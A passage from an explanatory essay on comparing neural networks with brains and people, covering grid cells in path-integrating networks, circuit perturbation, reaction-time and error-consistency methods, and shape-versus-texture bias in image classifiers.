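Some cells near a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fire when the rat reaches regularly spaced points on the floor of a room. The points for each cell form a triangular grid, so neuroscientists call these grid cells. One theory is that grid cells help with path integration, keeping track of one's position from one's own speed and direction. Someone who walks ten steps north and ten steps east in the dark can use it to work out that the starting point is to the south-west.

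Several research groups trained artificial networks to do path integration and found units that resembled grid cells. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of this work, describes an early study by Cueva and Wei in which the patterns were often square rather than triangular, and later studies in which they were triangular. Because the researchers had not trained the networks specifically to form grids, it seemed to many people that path integration itself required them, in both brains and machines.

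Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Most learned to keep track of position, but few developed grid cells. Whether grid cells appeared depended mostly on the output the networks were trained to produce. A network can report its position as a pair of coordinates, or through simulated place cells, each of which is active around one spot. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grid cells, and neither did those trained with place cells that had a simple bell-shaped response. Grid cells appeared when each place cell's response had a peak surrounded by a dip, with widths in a suitable range. The width the researchers chose also set the spacing of the grid.

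So the task alone does not produce grid cells. A researcher who already expected grid cells could adjust the output until they appeared, and readers of the published successes would not know how many other settings had failed.

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues, who had trained some of the earlier networks, replied that this was no surprise. They had already published a mathematical theory of which outputs should lead to grids, and they argued that grids appeared in the new networks exactly when the theory predicted them. This is a good defence of the theory, but it also narrows the claim the networks support, from "path integration leads to grid cells" to "path integration leads to grid cells if the output has a certain form". Experiments on animals are then needed to find out whether the brain's own place cells have that form.

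Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like activity even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They conclude that grids are an effective code for both brains and machines. But if grids also appear in networks that weren't trained to navigate, finding them in a network is weaker evidence that it navigates as a rat does.

Networks could also differ in how they use grid cells. In the usual hand-built models, cells that respond to both position and direction shift the network's activity as the animal moves. According to the 2026 review, no trained network had been reported to use this mechanism. A unit can therefore look just like a grid cell while the network around it updates its estimate of position in another way.

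### Telling mechanisms apart

Researchers can learn more by testing conditions under which rival mechanisms would behave differently than by finding another match under ordinary conditions. Heat and acid revealed such differences in the crab circuits, and there are several other ways to look for them.

One way to tell apart mechanisms that produce the same output is to interfere with a part. The stomach rhythm could come from cells that each keep their own time, or from a pacemaker that sets the timing for the rest. Haley and colleagues added picrotoxin, a poison that blocks most of the inhibitory connections. The pacemaker neurons kept firing in bursts, but the LP neuron fired steadily instead. LP evidently needs the pacemaker's interruptions to produce its own bursts. Researchers can also interfere with artificial networks by patching or switching off units, as they did to find out how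 Llama adds.

Damaging a circuit can reveal which parts matter, although some circuits keep working despite considerable damage. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 models of the stomach circuit with different settings but similar rhythms, then altered the settings of each. Changing the connections between cells disrupted the rhythms less than changing the cells' own ion channels. An experimenter who altered only the connections might wrongly conclude that the rhythm needed no particular settings.

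When two procedures give the same answers, timing can help tell them apart. In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits and then say whether a test digit was among them. Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, which suggested that people check the digits one after another. The increase was about the same whether the answer was yes or no, so people seemed to check the whole list even after finding a match. James Townsend later showed that a parallel process could produce the same delays if it had a fixed capacity to share among the digits. The reaction times therefore ruled out many procedures but did not establish whether people check the digits one at a time or all at once.

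Errors often reveal more than correct answers, since there are many ways to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann measured whether two observers fail on the same images. If they are right with probabilities p and q, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong with probability

e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time should agree in this sense on 68 per cent of images by chance. If they actually agree on a share a, their error consistency is

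κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

With agreement on 84 per cent of images, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Unrelated errors give 0 and identical ones give 1.

Image classifiers of different designs made very similar errors to one another, but their agreement with people was little better than chance. The same was true of CORnet-S, whose errors were much like those of an ordinary classifier, although it was then among the best models for predicting activity in the visual areas of monkeys' brains. Predicting this activity well did not mean that it recognised objects the way people do.

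### A cat with an elephant's skin

Part of the difference between people and image classifiers came from which features they used. A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and its fur, so a classifier that uses only one can give the same answer as a person who uses the other. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which outline and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin.

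Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture in an image, people chose the shape 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on about a million labelled photographs, chose the shape 22 per cent of the time. It usually chose the texture, answering "elephant" when the texture was elephant skin.

The network's design did not force it to rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer reliably indicated the label. A network of the same design, trained on these images, chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time. The two networks had different weights but the same mechanism, if the mechanism is described only as "a ResNet-50".

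Larger networks narrowed the gap further. In 2023 a Google model with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87 per cent of the time. That year Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos also tested Imagen, a program for generating pictures, which chose the shape 99 per cent of the time, slightly more often than people do. In models that answer questions about pictures, the preference for shape can also depend on the wording of the request. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) moved one model's preference between 49 and 72 per cent by changing only the instructions.

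The original interpretation is also in question. A picture with two conflicting cues shows which one an observer follows, but not how well the observer could use the other. Tom Burgert and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from images one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They concluded that the older classifiers relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than on texture. If they are right, the conflict test correctly detected that the classifiers differed from people but partly misidentified the difference.

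Imagen's score is the best example of why matching people's answers is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. To classify a picture, the researchers add random noise to it and have Imagen try to remove the noise, once for each possible label. The label that leads to the most accurate restoration is the answer. Nobody has proposed that people recognise a cat this way, yet Imagen and people nearly always give the same answer when shown a cat with elephant skin. Imagen's errors on other distorted images also resembled people's more closely than earlier classifiers' errors did, but less closely than one person's errors resemble another's.
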